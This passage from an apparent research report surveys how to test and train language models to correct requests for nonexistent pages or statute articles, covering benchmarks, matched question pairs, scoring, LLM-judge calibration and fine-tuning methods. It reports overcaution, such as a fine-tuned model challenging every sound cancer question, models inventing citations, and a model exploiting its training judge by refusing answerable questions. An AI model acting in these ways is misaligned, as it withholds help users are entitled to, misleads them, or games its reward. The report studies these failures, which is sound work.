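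GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, while Nemotron 49B got only 23.1%. The weaker models cited nonexistent sources most often, with a high of 5.8% for Amazon's Nova Lite. GPT-5.4 also did the marking, but the researchers found that it marked its own answers more harshly than human experts did. In a sample the experts checked by hand, they agreed every time it had flagged a citation as wrong or invented.

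Only about one in thirty of the faulty citations named something that doesn't exist, so a program that just checked whether each number exists would have passed the rest. If users got their article numbers from a chatbot, their requests could likewise contain many more wrong pairings than missing articles. Users who mistype a number or have a different edition may make other kinds of mistakes, and there don't seem to be any published counts of those.

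Manrique and colleagues also tested something close to a missing locator by asking models whether a particular law or rule exists. The models averaged 0.28 out of 1 on these questions, lower than on any other kind except questions about which judge decided a case, where they averaged 0.24. The score measures how well an answer matches an expert's, so 0.28 doesn't mean the models were right 28% of the time. Still, a model that does this badly when asked directly seems unlikely to correct a user's citation reliably from memory.

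The other test, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues' *LexAgentHallu* (2026), covers agents, which are models that can search and use other tools over several steps. It has 3,414 tasks in Chinese law and sorts errors into 27 types. Three of them match the ways a locator can be wrong:

| Type of error | Example from Chinese civil law |
|---|---|
| Invented source | Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has 1,260 articles |
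| Real source, wrong content | Article 1062 cited for a couple's joint debts, when it covers their joint property |
| Wrong level of detail | Paragraph 2 of Article 142 cited in place of paragraph 1 |

These labels are better than those in most tests, and someone marking replies about missing locations could reuse them. The headline results are less useful because they combine all 27 error types. The best of the 18 agents made at least one error in 89.0% of its attempts, but the error could be anything from a made-up article to a missed deadline. The tasks were also unusually hard. Zhou and colleagues kept a multiple-choice or similar question only if six other models had got it wrong in all four of their attempts.

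Their most relevant finding is that, on questions with a definite answer, agents that answered correctly had still made at least one legal error along the way in 68% of cases on average. A test that marks only the final answer would miss these errors. Most of the agents had a tool that returns the exact text of any article they name, so giving a model a lookup tool doesn't guarantee that the model will use it or read the result correctly.

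### Choosing a test

The best test to start from depends on which mistake matters most, and each would need changes.

| What to find out | Where to start | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model notices missing pages and figures in a long file | The questions about missing places in MMLongBench-Doc-V2 | Accept replies that correct the user and offer help |
| Whether it notices content that isn't where the user says | VRD-UQA, especially the changes to words like "Figure" | Show the model the whole document, and accept corrections |
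| Whether it accepts a wrong article number | Alrajeh's questions with false premises | Ask what the article says, and add articles beyond the end of the law |
| Whether its own citations are real | The Colombian study's three labels | Add a label for the wrong paragraph or clause |
| Whether it can explain a false assumption | CREPE | Use newer questions |

MMLongBench-Doc-V2 is the most practical choice for testing missing locations. Its questions, corrections and marking program are free to use, but the documents have to come from the original collection. In an afternoon, a developer could pick out the questions that name a missing page or figure. There may be only a few, so they would work better as a quick check than as a way to rank models. The VRD-UQA code is also public. Alrajeh promised to release the data protection questions when the paper is published, and Zhou and colleagues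 say their code is forthcoming.

These tests have no published scores for models from the last months of 2026. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors, and the VRD-UQA results come from much older models. Current models may well do better, but developers will have to run the tests on them to find out.

Even combined, these tests would not show whether an assistant responds well to a request for page 12 of an 11-page file. Testing that would require a user who assumes the page exists, a model that has the whole file, and scoring that ranks a helpful correction above a bare refusal. The test would also need to include the same request for a page that does exist.

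## Building a test and scoring the replies

A test of missing locations also needs questions about locations that exist, because otherwise a model that said every location was missing would get full marks. False locations are easy to make up, but it is harder to ensure that a model can identify them only by checking the document, and to score a helpful correction differently from a refusal.

### Writing the questions

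The test writer starts from a document with a location index that a person has checked. They write a realistic question with a true locator, such as "What does Article 33 of the GDPR say about breach notification?" They then make a matched pair by changing only the locator to a false one, such as Article 104.

Pairs matter because the wording of a question often reveals whether it can be answered. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* reports that a simple classifier using only the words in each question could separate the answerable from the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, an older test, with an AUC of 0.87. The two groups came from different sources and were worded differently. On CREPE, where both groups came from the same forum, the AUC was only 0.59.

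Tests with images have the same problem. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained small classifiers on only the questions or only the images from several such tests. On one test, a classifier that saw only the questions classified about 90% of items correctly. Another test made some questions unanswerable by blanking out table cells, and a classifier that saw only the images identified those questions more than 99% of the time.

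The number in a question can also reveal whether the locator is real. If every false locator is above 100 and every true one is below 50, a model can pass without opening the document. The test should use documents of different lengths, so that "page 12" is real in a 30-page lease and missing from an 11-page one. The test writer can also keep the question and remove the last pages of the file, but must then remove any contents list or cross-reference that mentions those pages. As a final check, the test writer can train a classifier on the questions without the documents. It should do no better than guessing, like He and Chen's classifier, which scored 48% on their own test.

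The false locators should also vary in their distance from the last real number. For an 11-page file, the writer could use pages 12, 14, 25 and 112. Page 12 is a likely off-by-one error, and 112 is a likely typing slip. The true locators should include pages 10 and 11, since a model that has learned to reject high numbers will wrongly report these pages as missing. Nobody seems to have measured whether models find near misses harder, so the results for each distance are worth reporting separately.

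### Seven pairs from the GDPR

Each row below makes two questions, one with each locator in the blank.

| Question | True locator | False locator | What the reply to the false version should say |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does ___ say about notifying the authority of a breach? | Article 33 | Article 104 | The law ends at Article 99, and Article 33 has the breach rules |
| Summarise ___. | Article 99 | Article 100 | The law ends at Article 99; what was the user looking for? |
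| What does ___ say about the 72-hour deadline? | Article 33 | Article 34 | Article 34 sets no such deadline; it is in Article 33 |
| What does ___ say about moving my data to another service? | Article 20 | Article 21 | Article 21 is about objecting to the use of data; Article 20 covers moving it |
| What does ___ say about transfers outside the EU? | Recital 104 | Article 104 | There is no Article 104; Recital 104 discusses transfers, and Articles 44 to 50 have the rules |
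| What does ___ say about correcting inaccurate data? | Article 16 | Article 16(2) | Article 16 has no numbered paragraphs; an answer that just cites Article 16 is also fine |
| What does ___ say about employees' data? | Article 88 | Article 88a | The law in force has no Article 88a; Article 88 covers employees' data |

The GDPR has no gaps in its numbering, so the test needs another document that does. The Saudi law that Alrajeh used is a good choice because its Article 32 was repealed. The test should also include some files with pages left out, where the right reply is that the assistant can't check. Replies about these files need a separate score because the locator may be valid.

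Anyone who uses a language model to write the questions should explicitly ask it to include locators, such as page numbers. *DocScope* (2026), a test on long documents, instructs its question-writing model to avoid page identifiers and describe the place in words, so its questions can't test whether the model being tested notices a wrong page number.

### Having a person check each item

Many generated questions can fail screening. He and Chen had 4,066 candidate questions meant to be unanswerable from a photograph. A second model checked each one against its picture and passed only 926. People then audited 100 items from the finished test and found 93% correctly labelled.

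Pairs made from an index should fail much less often, but a checker still has to open the file. The checker should confirm that the false locator matches nothing under any numbering scheme, that the true one leads to the expected content, and that the answer key gives the right place for the correction. For wrong pairings, the checker also has to confirm that the content isn't in both places.

Zhang's repairs to MMLongBench-Doc show the kinds of error that review can miss. Fourteen questions labelled unanswerable did have an answer in the document. Ten more were about a document that the test's makers had distributed under the wrong filename, so models received a different file. Another question asked for two more companies from a slide deck. Two rounds of review took the answer to be "none", and only an automatic check showed that the deck had one. Both the lookup and a reader should therefore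 check each item. Such errors lower strong models' scores most, because a weak model would have got the question wrong anyway.

### Asking the question plainly

The prompt shouldn't mention that a location might be missing. He and Chen gave three closed models unanswerable questions about photographs. The models recognised 94.9% of them when asked to judge whether each question was answerable, but declined only 16.3% when simply asked the questions. Asking for this judgement also reduced the share of answerable questions the models accepted from 98.0% to 68.4%.

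A test that asks "Does page 12 exist?" would make most models look far better than they are in use. A developer whose product has a standing instruction about missing pages should include that instruction in the test, since users will get the model with it.

### Keeping training and test documents apart

Developers should split the questions into training and test sets by document, keeping both halves of each pair in the same set. Different versions of a document, such as the EU and British texts of the GDPR, should also stay together. If developers split the questions at random, the GDPR will end up in both sets, and a model could pass by memorising that it ends at Article 99, without learning to check.

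At least one numbering style should appear only in the test. For example, developers could train on page and article numbers, and test on Roman-numeral pages and contracts whose clause numbers restart in each schedule. They should report scores for familiar and unfamiliar styles separately. A model that does well only on the familiar styles has probably learned what a wrong page number looks like, and will fail on contracts with schedules.

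### Scoring the replies

Some existing scoring rules treat corrections and refusals the same. The one in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) counts "Leopards don't have wings" as an abstention, so a model that always said "I can't answer that" could get the same score as one that corrected every user. The scores below count corrections and refusals separately.

| Score | What to count | Out of |
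|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | Replies that say the locator is wrong and help with the likely intent | All false locators |
| Fabrication rate | Replies that present content as coming from the false location | All false locators |
| Bare refusal rate | Replies that decline, or ask a question, without saying what is wrong | All false locators |
| Silent repair rate | Replies that answer from the right place without mentioning the error | All false locators |
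| False-alarm rate | Replies that say a location is missing or wrong | All true locators |
| Correction accuracy | Corrective replies whose every statement about the document is right | All corrective replies |

A reply that summarises Article 104 and then adds that the GDPR has only 99 articles counts as fabrication. A reply that only says the locator does not exist is better than a bare refusal, and graders can record it separately if it is common. The rates for false locators should add up to 100%, which is a check on the grading.

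Correction accuracy needs its own score because models often deny a premise for the wrong reason. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, when prompted to point out false assumptions, Llama 3.1 8B contested 74% of those in CREPE's questions. An automatic comparison with the reference corrections confirmed a correct answer for only 47% of those questions. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 76% and 61%. The comparison missed some good corrections that used different words, so the true correction rates are probably higher. With locators, the grader can simply check the stated last article and the suggested place against the index.

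A low false-alarm rate doesn't mean that the answers are right. If a user asks about page 9, which exists, and the model summarises page 8, the answer is wrong but doesn't count as a false alarm. Graders should therefore also mark the content of answers about real places. They can also count the pairs in which the model correctly handles both the request for a real place and the request for a nonexistent one. A model that challenges every request, or answers every request, gets no pairs right. *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) found that instructions to abstain affected different models differently, and concluded that accuracy on supported answers and false refusals need to be evaluated together.

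### Checking an automatic judge against people

Code can check whether a reply contains "99" or "Article 33", but a reader has to judge whether the reply corrects the request or only refuses it. Most developers will use a language model as the judge. The judge should receive the facts from the location index with each reply, so that it doesn't have to find them.

Any judge makes two kinds of error, accepting bad replies and rejecting good ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these errors distort a score and how to undo the damage. Let *q*₁ be the share of good replies that the judge accepts and *q*₀ the share of bad replies that it rejects. Then:

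true rate = (reported rate + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In their example, *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.7. With that judge, a model that really corrects 10% of false locators would appear to correct 36%, and a model that corrects 95% would appear to correct 87%. The measured gap between the two models would be 51 points instead of 85.

To estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀, people have to label a sample of the replies the judge has scored. Lee and colleagues calculate that with this judge and a reported score of 30%, about 200 labelled replies would narrow the uncertainty to a range of 10 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one sample can be used for every model in a comparison. A judge may recognise one model's style of correction more reliably than another's.

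False alarms need extra care because they should be rare. Suppose a model raises them on 0.1% of true locators, and the judge catches them all but also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers. The reported rate would be about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the judge's mistakes. People should read every reply that the judge flags as a false alarm, which won't take long if there are few.

A developer may also want to know whether the judge is good enough to replace people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples. It leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person's labels and the judge's with the labels of the others. The judge wins a round if it matches the others better than the left-out person does, or only slightly worse, an allowance made because the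 judge is much cheaper. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people.

That test requires the same people to label all the examples. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It replaces one human label on each item with the judge's label and measures whether the labels then agree less. About 100 items are often enough. The paper tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets, and the judges passed in only 35% of the combinations, or 47% when each used its best prompt. Whether a judge passed depended mostly on the task, so one that passed on someone else's data may fail on corrections of page numbers.

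### When catching more errors makes ordinary answers worse

The best evidence for testing true locators comes from *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026), which tested whether methods that help models catch false assumptions also worsen their answers to normal questions. It used four existing tests, (QA)2, CREPE, Cancer-Myth and the single-step questions from Syn-QA2, because they include both normal questions and questions with false assumptions.

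The models were Gemini 3 Flash and four open models of roughly 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Wang and colleagues compared plain answering with several groups of methods:

- **Instructions.** One prompt told the model to look for errors before answering. Another method asked whether the question contained a false assumption and used the verdict to write the answer.
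- **Automatic prompt tuning.** A program called GEPA rewrote the prompt repeatedly to raise its score, using either false-assumption questions alone or both kinds.
- **Extracting and checking.** The model listed the question's assumptions, checked each one and then answered. Two published variants, PreWoMe and Question to Statement, work in a similar way.
- **Changing the model.** One method switched off some of the model's attention heads, and another fine-tuned it.

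Most methods ran separately with no supporting passages, with the four most relevant passages, and with all available passages. Gemini could also search the web. Gemini 3 Flash scored every answer on one of two scales and gave gibberish a 0.

| Score | Question with a false assumption | Normal question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores or reinforces the false claim | Says or implies that the question contains a false claim |
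| 2 | May notice the claim, but doesn't clearly call it false or corrects it badly | Answers only partly, and mostly questions the premise |
| 3 | Refuses, or says that the claim needs checking | Neither rejects the question nor answers it |
| 4 | Calls the claim false and explains why, with small errors | Answers, with a few unnecessary caveats |
| 5 | Calls the claim false and explains why, fully and accurately | Answers directly without questioning the premise |

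In almost all settings, methods that did better on questions with false assumptions did worse on normal questions. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth without passages. The last column applies the study's weighting, explained below, to the published percentages.

| Method | False assumptions: scored 5 | Normal questions: scored 5 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
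| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |
| Told to look for errors first | 54% | 55% | 3.80 |
| Extract and check | 57% | 63% | 3.80 |
| PreWoMe | 87% | 55% | 3.75 |
| Question to Statement | 84% | 53% | 3.59 |
| Prompt tuned on false assumptions only | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| Asked whether an assumption is false | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |

Tuning the prompt only on questions with false assumptions led the model to catch nearly all of those assumptions but answer only about a fifth of normal questions properly. With a prompt tuned on both kinds of question, it caught half of the false assumptions and answered normal questions almost as well as before. The balance of examples matters, but by the same weighting, the mixed prompt still did worse than plain answering on CREPE and Syn-QA2.

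Wang and colleagues traced the trade-off to the checking step. They gave models single assumptions, already extracted, and asked whether each was true. On Cancer-Myth without passages, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false assumptions but accepted only 32.8% of the true ones (38 of 116). Acceptance of true assumptions fell to 21.6% when the model was allowed to reason, and it was 31% with web search. These figures are for single assumptions, so they aren't comparable with the scores for whole answers.

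Some of those rejections may have been reasonable. One of the researchers wrote out the assumptions behind the normal questions, a task that didn't require medical expertise. In one question, a doctor had advised a pregnant patient with breast cancer to end the pregnancy. The researcher wrote the assumption as "ending a pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment", which a careful checker might well reject without knowing the patient. The Syn-QA2 results avoid this problem because they rest on simple facts from a database. Gemini accepted 74% of the true assumptions in Syn-QA2, which is much better, but it still rejected about one in four.

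*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* independently found the same pattern, in which models object more often without getting better at telling false premises from sound ones. The prompt that made Llama 3.1 8B contest 74% of false premises also made it contest 57% of sound ones, with made-up claims such as "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". Qwen2.5 7B contested sound premises slightly more often than false ones.

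The judging in Wang and colleagues' study has weaknesses. They ran Calderon and colleagues' test with three graduate students and 150 answers, and the judge won all six comparisons. But they left out Cancer-Myth because it requires medical expertise, and Gemini judged its own answers as well as the others'. The scale for normal questions also ignores correctness, so a model that confidently gives a wrong answer can still score 5, which favours plain answering.

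### How often users get it wrong

The harm from false alarms depends on how many questions are sound, so Wang and colleagues estimated the share of sound questions in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They drew and labelled messages ending in a question mark until they had 100 usable questions, of which about 13 contained a false presupposition. Earlier studies had found false presuppositions in 21% of search queries and 25% of questions on the forum CREPE draws on.

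The 13% figure is rough. With only 100 questions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The two people who labeled the questions also disagreed on 15% of the labels, roughly as many as they counted as false. Still, 13% is far below the half or more that many tests contain.

The study's weighted score uses this estimate. If *V*F is a method's average score on questions with false assumptions and *V*T its average on normal ones, then:

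weighted score = 0.13 × *V*F + 0.87 × *V*T

Wang and colleagues conclude that plain answering is the best method by this score. That conclusion depends on treating a lost point as equally bad on both scales. A lawyer who files a letter citing Article 104 might have preferred several needless caveats.

Nobody seems to have published how often locators in particular are wrong. A developer can estimate it from their own logs by extracting the locators, looking them up and having a person read the ones marked "absent". The count will miss locators that exist but are paired with the wrong content.

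### Why a small false-alarm rate can still be too high

If false locators are rare, even a careful model can be wrong most of the time when it corrects someone. As an invented example, suppose users send 10,000 requests with locators and 2% of the locators are false.

| | 5% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False locators | 200 | 200 |
| Corrected (95%) | 190 | 190 |
| True locators | 9,800 | 9,800 |
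| Wrongly challenged | 490 | about 10 |
| Share of all challenges that are right | 28% | 95% |

The model in the first column would look excellent on a test with equal numbers of true and false locators, because 95% of its challenges there would be right. In use, about seven in ten of its challenges would tell users that a real place is missing or wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of locators that are false, *c* the correction rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of challenges that are right is:

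*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With these numbers, the false-alarm rate has to fall below about 1.9% before even half of the challenges are right.

Measuring such low rates takes many true locators. If a model raises no false alarms on 300 of them, its real rate could still be as high as about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 true locators with no false alarms. Matched pairs alone won't supply that many, but the location index lists thousands of real places, and a program can easily turn them into questions. These extra questions should come from many documents, since 3,000 questions about one contract would show little about the model's false-alarm rate on others.

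### Whether a lookup could ease the trade-off

In Wang and colleagues' study, the checking step failed because the models rejected assumptions they couldn't confirm. It is hard to confirm that a cancer treatment suits a patient, but a lookup in a complete index can easily confirm whether the GDPR has an Article 104, and it gives the same answer every time. An assistant that challenges a location only when the lookup returns "absent" should catch most missing locations with very few false alarms. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues tested retrieved passages and web search but not exact lookup.

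*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* gives the idea some indirect support. When a classifier trained on Llama's hidden states selected which questions to challenge, the model contested 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. When the same number of questions were selected at random, it contested 26% and 20%. Since even a mediocre outside signal made the model more selective, an accurate one should help more.

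The remaining false alarms would come mostly from errors in the index, and each error would cause the assistant to give the same false alarm to every user who asked about that place. Catching wrong pairings would still depend on how well the model reads the passage. To measure how much the lookup helps, a developer can run the same matched pairs with and without the lookup result in the prompt, and compare the correction and false-alarm rates separately for missing locations and wrong pairings.

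## Training the model to correct the location

A lookup can show whether the GDPR has an Article 104, but the model still has to run the lookup, act on the result and write a useful reply. Developers can train a model to do all three. The closest published training work covers false premises, questions that a document or image can't answer, and wrong legal citations. The case for training on missing pages and articles therefore assumes that results from those tasks will carry over.

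An instruction takes less work than training, so it is worth trying first. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered questions about images and documents so that about half had no answer, for example by hiding a page or changing a number. On their science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 1.2% of the unanswerable ones when the prompt put no pressure on it to decline. A prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers raised this to 41.7% and barely changed accuracy on answerable questions. Having a second agent check each answer raised it to 82.9% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 60.7% to 38.2%.

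Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models need training in when to abstain, rather than better prompts or more agents. They didn't train a model, so their results show that prompting has limits but don't show that training helps. Their questions are also harder than "Is there a page 12?", so an instruction may work better for missing pages.

### Recall, reading or a lookup

A developer who trains a model has to choose what it should learn. The model could memorise the structure of particular documents, such as that the GDPR ends at Article 99. It could instead learn to work out the structure from the text it receives, or to use a lookup tool before it answers.

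Memorising works poorly even for a fixed body of law. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained two open models to cite Chinese statutes from memory. They count a wrong provision number and an invented provision as separate types of error. Training on about 16,000 examples raised the share of statutes that GLM4 Chat 9B cited with the right name, number and content from 6.5% to 38.4%. This was well above GPT-4o's 16.0%, but about six in ten citations still contained an error.

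A memorised structure can't help with a lease that the model has never seen, and it goes out of date. If an amendment added Article 88a to the GDPR, a model that had memorised the earlier articles would still respond that Article 88a doesn't exist. Hu and colleagues compared their method with retrieval only by how closely the answers resembled reference answers, so they don't show that memorising provisions works better than looking them up.

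Reading should transfer better, because the steps are the same for every document. The model finds the last page mark and compares it with the number in the request. *InSight-doc* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of transfer. The paper describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to view a whole document at low resolution and zoom in where it needs detail. On the unanswerable questions in MMLongBench-Doc, which was not a training source, the F1 score rose from 55.9 to 75.1 at the higher of two starting resolutions. Giving the original model the zoom tool without training raised its score to 62.7, so training accounts for most of the gain.

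A lookup should transfer best, because the model has to learn only when to call it and how to act on the result, while the index holds everything specific to the document. This is an inference, and a model that has a tool may still use it badly, as Zhou and colleagues' legal agents did.

The table shows one training example for reading and one for a lookup.

| | Reading the text | Calling a lookup |
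|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | All 11 pages of a lease, headed "Page 1 of 11" to "Page 11 of 11" | The text of Article 33 of the GDPR, and a lookup tool |
| Request | What does page 12 say about the deposit? | What does Article 104 of the GDPR say about breach notification? |
| Call the model should make | None | check("Article 104", "GDPR") |
| Result from the software | None | ABSENT, last: Article 99 |
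| Target reply | "The lease has 11 pages, so there is no page 12. The deposit terms are on page 4: you pay one month's rent, and the landlord returns it within 30 days of the end of the lease." | "The GDPR has no Article 104; it ends at Article 99. Under Article 33, an organisation must notify its data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk." |

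Each example needs a matching one that cites a real location, such as page 4 or Article 33, and has a target reply that simply answers the question. The lookup examples should also cover the results "ambiguous" and "unknown", where the right reply is often to ask the user a question. The developer should train the model to produce the lookup call and the reply, but not the lookup result, which the software supplies. Otherwise the model may learn to write results itself.

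Well-known laws make poor lookup examples on their own, because a model can give the target reply from memory and ignore the lookup result. Invented contracts and statutes avoid this problem. They are also safer than altered copies of the GDPR, which could teach the model false facts about a real law.

### Learning from example replies

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce target replies, one token at a time. Each example needs a document, a request and a good reply. It is the simplest method, and the easiest way to teach the order of the parts in a corrective reply.

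Researchers tried this kind of training on false premises in 2023, using a dataset they had built called FalseQA. According to Wang and colleagues, the researchers fine-tuned models on the dataset's absurd questions together with normal ones. They added school science questions from the ARC-DA set so that the models would keep their ability to answer.

Wang and colleagues repeated this method in 2026 with Qwen2.5 7B, training separate versions for Cancer-Myth and CREPE. The table shows the share of replies that got the top score of 5 before and after training, when the model had no supporting passages.

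| Questions | False assumptions, before | False assumptions, after | Normal, before | Normal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | 1% | 62% | 100% | 0% |
| CREPE | 20% | 13% | 97% | 92% |

After training on Cancer-Myth, the model told every user who asked a sound question about cancer that the question contained a false claim. The training data probably explains this. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its normal questions, so the researchers used only its 383 false-premise training questions and took all the sound ones from ARC-DA. This meant the model could fit the data by challenging any question about cancer. When it also received all the supporting passages, 82% of its replies to false-premise questions got the lowest score, and it still challenged every sound question.

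If a developer trains a model on requests for nonexistent GDPR articles and mixes in general knowledge questions for balance, the model could easily learn to deny that any GDPR article exists. Matched pairs guard against this because each false locator comes with a true one from the same document.

This shortcut wasn't available in CREPE, because its questions with true and false assumptions came from the same forum. The training didn't help at all there, possibly because correcting a mistake about physics takes knowledge that a few thousand examples don't supply. Correcting a request for page 12 of an 11-page lease takes less knowledge if the input contains the page count. If it doesn't, the target reply "The lease has 11 pages" teaches the model to guess a number. Before training, a program should therefore check that every fact in a target reply appears in the input or in a lookup result.

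### Deciding before replying

Some models can detect that a question has no answer and still answer it. He and Chen tried to prevent this with Rep2Act, a method that trains a model to write A for "answerable" or U for "unanswerable", then its reasoning, then its reply. They trained the model on 1,226 questions about photographs, each with a written explanation of what the photograph does or doesn't show.

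Ordinary fine-tuning on the letters wasn't enough, so they added three further training signals. One trains a small classifier to predict the right letter from the model's hidden states. Another applies a penalty unless the model prefers the right letter by a clear margin:

penalty = max(0, *γ* − *s*(*v*A − *v*U))

The terms *v*A and *v*U are the model's raw scores for the two letters, *s* is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, and *γ* is the required gap. The remaining signal makes the reply follow the letter. It applies a penalty unless the reference reply is sufficiently more probable after the right letter than after the wrong one.

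The share of questions that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered or declined rose from 56.7% to 86.3%. Without the margin penalty and the comparison of replies, the share was 73.0%. Adding only the margin penalty raised it to 78.3%, but 11% of the replies then contradicted the letter the model had just written. Adding the comparison as well reduced these contradictions to less than 1% of replies.

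The gains mostly disappeared on tests from other sources. The 3B model improved from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench, which includes questions about tables and code, and from 50.6% to 55.4% on another set of image questions. The training photographs all came from one collection, so the model may have learned to recognize missing answers in those pictures but little that applies elsewhere. Training on locators should therefore use many kinds of documents and several numbering styles.

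The format would suit locators well. The model could write "present", "absent", "ambiguous" or "unknown" before its reply, and the software could compare that word with the lookup result and block the reply if they don't match.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Preference training uses two replies to the same request, a better one and a worse one. In its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), training makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the model. This can teach distinctions that a target reply alone leaves unclear. For page 12 of the 11-page lease, the better reply is the correction, and the worse one could be:

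- an invented summary of page 12
- "I can't help with that"
- a correction that says the lease has 10 pages

When a request is for page 9, which exists, the better reply in the pair is an ordinary answer and the worse one says the page is missing. Without pairs like this, the model would learn only to prefer corrections.

After supervised fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues had the model answer its training questions again and paired each poor answer with the reference answer. They trained the model on those pairs to prefer the reference answers, then repeated the process twice. Each time, they dropped the questions for which the model now cited the right statutes and gave an answer close to the reference. Standard DPO only compares the two answers, so they also rewarded the model directly for reproducing the reference answer when its own had cited statutes wrongly.

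Fine-tuning alone had brought GLM4's correct citations to 26.9%. Standard DPO added less than two percentage points, while three rounds of the modified method raised the figure to 38.4%. When the researchers kept the easy questions in, the modified method reached only 28.5%, so concentrating on the remaining mistakes seems to matter a great deal. To train a model to correct locators, a developer could run it on its training requests after each round and keep those where it still invents content or wrongly flags a valid location.

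InSight-doc also looked for difficult examples, using a different model to find them. From 5,812 real questions that its documents and posters couldn't answer, it reports keeping the 1,614 that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model failed to decline. A table in the paper gives 5,008 for what seems to be the same step, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If some questions are wrongly labelled unanswerable, a strong model will answer them correctly and the filter will keep them as difficult cases, so the labels should be checked after filtering.

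Difficult questions also make it hard to get good examples. The researchers' system for generating solutions produced usable ones for only 501 unanswerable questions. They added 3,196 more by making small changes to answerable questions, such as swapping a name, number or date, and had a second model confirm that the document did not answer the changed questions.

These altered questions make up 86% of the unanswerable examples in InSight-doc's supervised training. The prompt used to generate them prohibited questions about missing pages, so the results are better evidence about requests for content that isn't in a document than about requests for missing pages, such as page 12 of an 11-page file.

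### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The developer needs documents, requests and a reliable scorer, but no target replies. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) and InSight-doc both used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several replies to the same request and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

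Suppose a model writes eight replies to a request for page 12 of the 11-page lease. A correction earns 1 point, a question to the user earns 0 and an invented summary loses 3. If the model writes two corrections, one question and five invented summaries, the average score is (2 + 0 − 15) / 8, or about −1.6. Training then reinforces the corrections most, but it also reinforces the question, because 0 is above the average. Later, when most of the replies are corrections, the same question scores below the average and training makes it less likely.

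If all eight replies are invented summaries, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the request. This is a good reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning, so that at least some of the replies are corrections. Both research teams began this way.

*Judge Before Answer* generated its data automatically. One model picked out a fact from a photograph and wrote a caption around it. Another turned the caption into a question that assumed either the true fact or a false replacement. The researchers rewarded the trained model for using the right format, answering correctly and reasoning soundly, with another language model judging the reasoning. They rewarded sound reasoning because a model can reach the right verdict through reasoning that doesn't support it.

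The gains were modest. The model's overall score for recognising whether a premise was true or false rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. Of the premises it accepted, 74.9% were true, up from 70.9%, so about a quarter were still false. The paper reports results only for the final model, so it is unclear how much the reinforcement learning or the reasoning reward contributed. The same automatic process produced the training and test questions, which makes the test easier than one using a new kind of document would be.

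Code can do much of the scoring for locators. It can check a correction's last page and suggested location against the index, and give the full point only if both are right. A language model is still needed to judge whether the reply answers the question, and InSight-doc found that the model being trained can exploit such a judge. One version of the judge gave credit for refusing questions that had answers.

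On 150 replies that people had labelled, the faulty version of the judge accepted 10 bad replies. A stricter version accepted only 1 but rejected 22 good ones. The final version accepted 2 bad replies and rejected 6 good ones. Accepting a bad reply is the worse error in training, because rewarding it teaches the model to produce more like it.

The researchers took two other precautions against excessive refusal. About 45% of their reinforcement learning questions were unanswerable, but they sampled the set so that only 14% of the questions the model saw were. They also added 2,176 multiple-choice questions in which "not enough information" was always a wrong option. The equivalent for locators would be many requests for the last real page of a document.

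Reinforcement learning can also make abstention worse if the reward doesn't account for it. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), cited by Madhusudhan and colleagues, found that fine-tuning models for reasoning made them worse at abstaining. Developers who train a model to correct locators should rerun the locator test after any further training on mathematics or code.

### Setting the rewards

The rewards determine how sure the model should be before it corrects someone. Suppose that a right answer or a right correction earns 1 point, asking or checking earns 0, and a fabrication or a false alarm costs 3. Let *p* be the chance that the place is missing, given what the model has seen. If the model answers as though the place exists, its average reward is:

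(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−3) = 1 − 4*p*

If it says that the place is missing, its average reward is:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−3) = 4*p* − 3

Asking always earns 0, so answering is better when 1 − 4*p* is above 0 (*p* below 25%), and correcting is better when 4*p* − 3 is above 0 (*p* above 75%). Between those points, the model should ask or check.

| Chance that the place is missing | Answer | Correct | Ask or check | Best choice |
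|---|---|---|---|---|
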